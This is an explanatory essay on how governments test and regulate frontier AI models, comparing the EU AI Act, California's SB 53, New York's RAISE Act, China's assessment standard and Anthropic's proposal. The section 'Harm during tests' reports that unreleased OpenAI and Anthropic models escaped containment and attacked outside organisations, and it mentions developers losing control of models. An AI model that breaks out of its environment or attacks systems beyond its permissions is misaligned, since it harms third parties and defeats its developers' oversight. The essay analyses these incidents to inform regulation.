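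Deployers will also have to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. Public bodies and some companies, including life insurers, will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. None of these duties explicitly requires a deployer to measure the system's accuracy on its own cases, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model.

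### California, New York and China

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. By the time such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though it does not have to involve any. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risk from internal use, which many other laws do not cover.

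The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act still gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and sets up an oversight office in New York's financial regulator.

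That ban would have been hard to apply because there is no agreed measure of unreasonable risk. Without the ban, neither state can act on a bad test result before release unless the developer has broken its own framework or misreported something.

Of these jurisdictions, only China requires clearance before launch. Since 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Officials can run their own tests, refuse to register the service or order changes.

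A 2024 technical standard used for these assessments sets pass marks. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When it checks a sample of at least 1,000 answers by hand, at least 90% must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer. Without the second limit, a chatbot could pass the refusal test by refusing everything. But a service could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still meet the 90% mark, so the check is poorly suited to finding rare dangers. The assessment also mostly concerns what a service says, including about politics, and could easily miss a model's ability to break into computer networks.

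### Countries that host no leading developer

Most governments have to regulate models that companies build elsewhere. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Sixteen of the twenty addressed at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were legally binding. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

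Many of these governments have set up bodies that can test models, but almost none of those bodies can act on what they find. Binding duties usually fall on deployers, online platforms and firms that a regulator already supervises for other reasons. Prohibitions cover uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement usually can't begin until harm has occurred.

The survey is a working paper, and its figures are as of 30 July 2026. Counting provisions gives major and minor duties equal weight, but the absence of binding evaluation duties outside the EU doesn't depend on that weighting.

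### Harm during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations before the companies had finished testing the models. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. MLex reports that, because of this exemption, lawyers and legislators disagree about whether the Act covers the attacks.

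The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary trials outside a laboratory or simulation, intended to gather data about a system. If a model accidentally escapes and attacks a real company's servers, it is acting in the real world, but the incident fits that definition badly.

The Commission could also base an argument on internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the outside evaluator Apollo Research, concludes that the Act arguably covers a system once its developer starts using it internally, unless the developer built it solely for scientific research. Testing before internal use arguably falls outside the Act. On this reading, the Act would cover a model that staff already use for everyday coding but not one still waiting for its first internal approval.

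The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports part of this. A model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. But the rule may not cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's own use of their systems, because both are American companies and the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as doing so "in the Union". Pistillo examines other ways the Act might apply, including one for systems whose output is used in the EU.

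The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. The Code of Practice likewise covers a model's whole life. A developer that releases a model could therefore have to answer for how it handled the earlier tests. These rules wouldn't help with a model that never reaches the market, and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

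Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the AI Act in the European Parliament, wants the Commission to clarify its reading as soon as possible, and thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption covers models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risks, argues that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for such models. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the testing at the two companies, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Lagodinsky replied that this wasn't enough for legal certainty.

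The exemption makes sense because researchers have to test unfinished models to find out whether they are safe, so they can't be expected to prove safety first. That reason is much weaker when a test puts outsiders at risk. Legislators could keep the exemption for contained research and still require developers of the most capable models to verify the containment and report any breach. Other laws, such as those against computer intrusion, still apply to exempt tests.

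Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the European Commission's inquiry on 14 October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies involved had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

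In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had hit any organisation based in the EU. Another incident involving OpenAI's models, which came to light around the start of September, targeted a German website.

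Californian law avoids the question of market placement by covering internal use directly, but it leaves a gap by counting a loss of control as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that broke into three companies and injured nobody would probably not qualify, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the EU's that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are too small to report individually.

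### Where the duty should fall

Anthropic (2026) published a proposal in June, mainly for the US government. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. At least one qualified outside evaluator would regularly examine their models and publish a review of their risk reports.

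Anthropic also thinks there should eventually be some way to block dangerous models, and it offers options for how to do this. In one, an agency could act if a developer hadn't completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could impose fines, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

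Anthropic has an interest in its proposal because it already publishes risk reports and lets METR review them. A law requiring both would burden it less than it would a rival that does neither. Anthropic also doesn't fully follow the proposal itself. It kept the right to veto METR's October review, although the proposal would generally leave evaluators free to publish anything that isn't confidential.

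The US administration prefers voluntary testing without licensing, as in Executive Order 14409. Supporters of this approach can point out that nobody yet knows where to set a legal pass mark, and that a voluntary scheme can change as fast as the models do. However, a company can refuse testing, or take part and then release the model whatever the testers find.

Others would place most duties on deployers. The Center for Data Innovation, a US technology think tank, has long argued that the organisation operating an algorithm should be the one held accountable, since it decides how the algorithm is used. Schwab and colleagues describe a related argument by Anton Leicht, who thinks countries without a leading developer have little hope of constraining American companies and should concentrate on how organisations use those companies' models.

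Placing duties on deployers works reasonably well for a hospital or a bank, where an existing regulator can ask whether the product is good enough for patients or customers. It works badly for a criminal who uses a model to attack a power company, because the criminal won't submit test results. It also can't address harm during a developer's own tests, when there is no separate deployer. The case for duties on deployers is therefore strongest for ordinary products, while a few severe dangers provide the strongest case for duties on developers, and a government could adopt both.

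Any of these arrangements could fail if the regulator came to serve the industry it oversees, a problem known as capture. Anthropic would limit the agency's discretion, require equal treatment of all developers and allow quick appeals to the courts. Those limits would also stop a government from using safety rules to punish a company it disliked. However, one of Anthropic's options bars the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If a government laboratory found a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed, the agency couldn't act on it unless the laboratory was itself the evaluator.

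Voluntary testing has a similar problem, because testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid upsetting it. Spreading the work among hospital, banking and other regulators makes it harder for one industry to capture them all, but few of those regulators are likely to understand the underlying models.

The cost to small firms is a better argument against duties on deployers than against Anthropic's proposal. The most basic audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cost a company with $500 million in revenue only about 0.1% of its revenue. A small clinic that had to validate every AI product properly might have to stop using them. The EU's amending law simplifies paperwork and reduces penalties for smaller companies, but keeps most of the substantive requirements. Exempting small developers is risky, because a small company could one day train a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts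 that the computing power needed to do this may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

Evaluator shopping means choosing the least demanding evaluator. A legal duty to hire an evaluator could make it worse, since a company that never wanted a review would have to buy one. Anthropic suggests that a government agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. It also suggests that developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on a single client.

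Pooled funding would help, but an independent body should set the contributions and award the work. If developers controlled the fund together, they could cut off a harsh evaluator's funding more effectively than any one of them could alone. Random assignment also needs several competent evaluators for each kind of danger, and these may not exist yet.

A mandatory test can also give false assurance, because people tend to trust an official pass, as they did with Volkswagen's diesels. A hospital might skip its own trial of an AI sepsis tool because the underlying model had passed a government test for bioweapons, which doesn't cover sepsis. Secret voluntary tests have much the same effect if the public learns that a government examined a model but not what it found. Publishing what each test covered would reduce the problem, as would keeping companies liable for harm after they pass. Anthropic's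 proposal says that compliance shouldn't by itself protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

Finally, a developer that sells worldwide could face the same tests in dozens of countries, and researchers disagree about how serious this is. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that separate national rules are fairly cheap, because a company can sell an identical model everywhere and change only the documents. They report another that the EU's code requires changes to the model itself, which makes it a worldwide standard for the companies that sign. In either case, repeated tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons would be expensive and would leave more unprotected copies of a model to guard.

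Mutual recognition would let one country accept another's tests, as EU members already do for new cars. The amending law applies a similar idea within the EU by letting the Commission lift AI Act requirements where a product's own safety rules give equal protection. Mutual recognition between countries requires tests that foreign officials can inspect, which rules out a classified American benchmark. If one laboratory missed a danger, it could also go unnoticed everywhere. A reasonable compromise would be to share the results of routine tests and have a second team repeat the few most important ones using different methods. Each government could still decide for itself whether to allow a release, since countries may accept the same evidence but disagree about how much risk to take.
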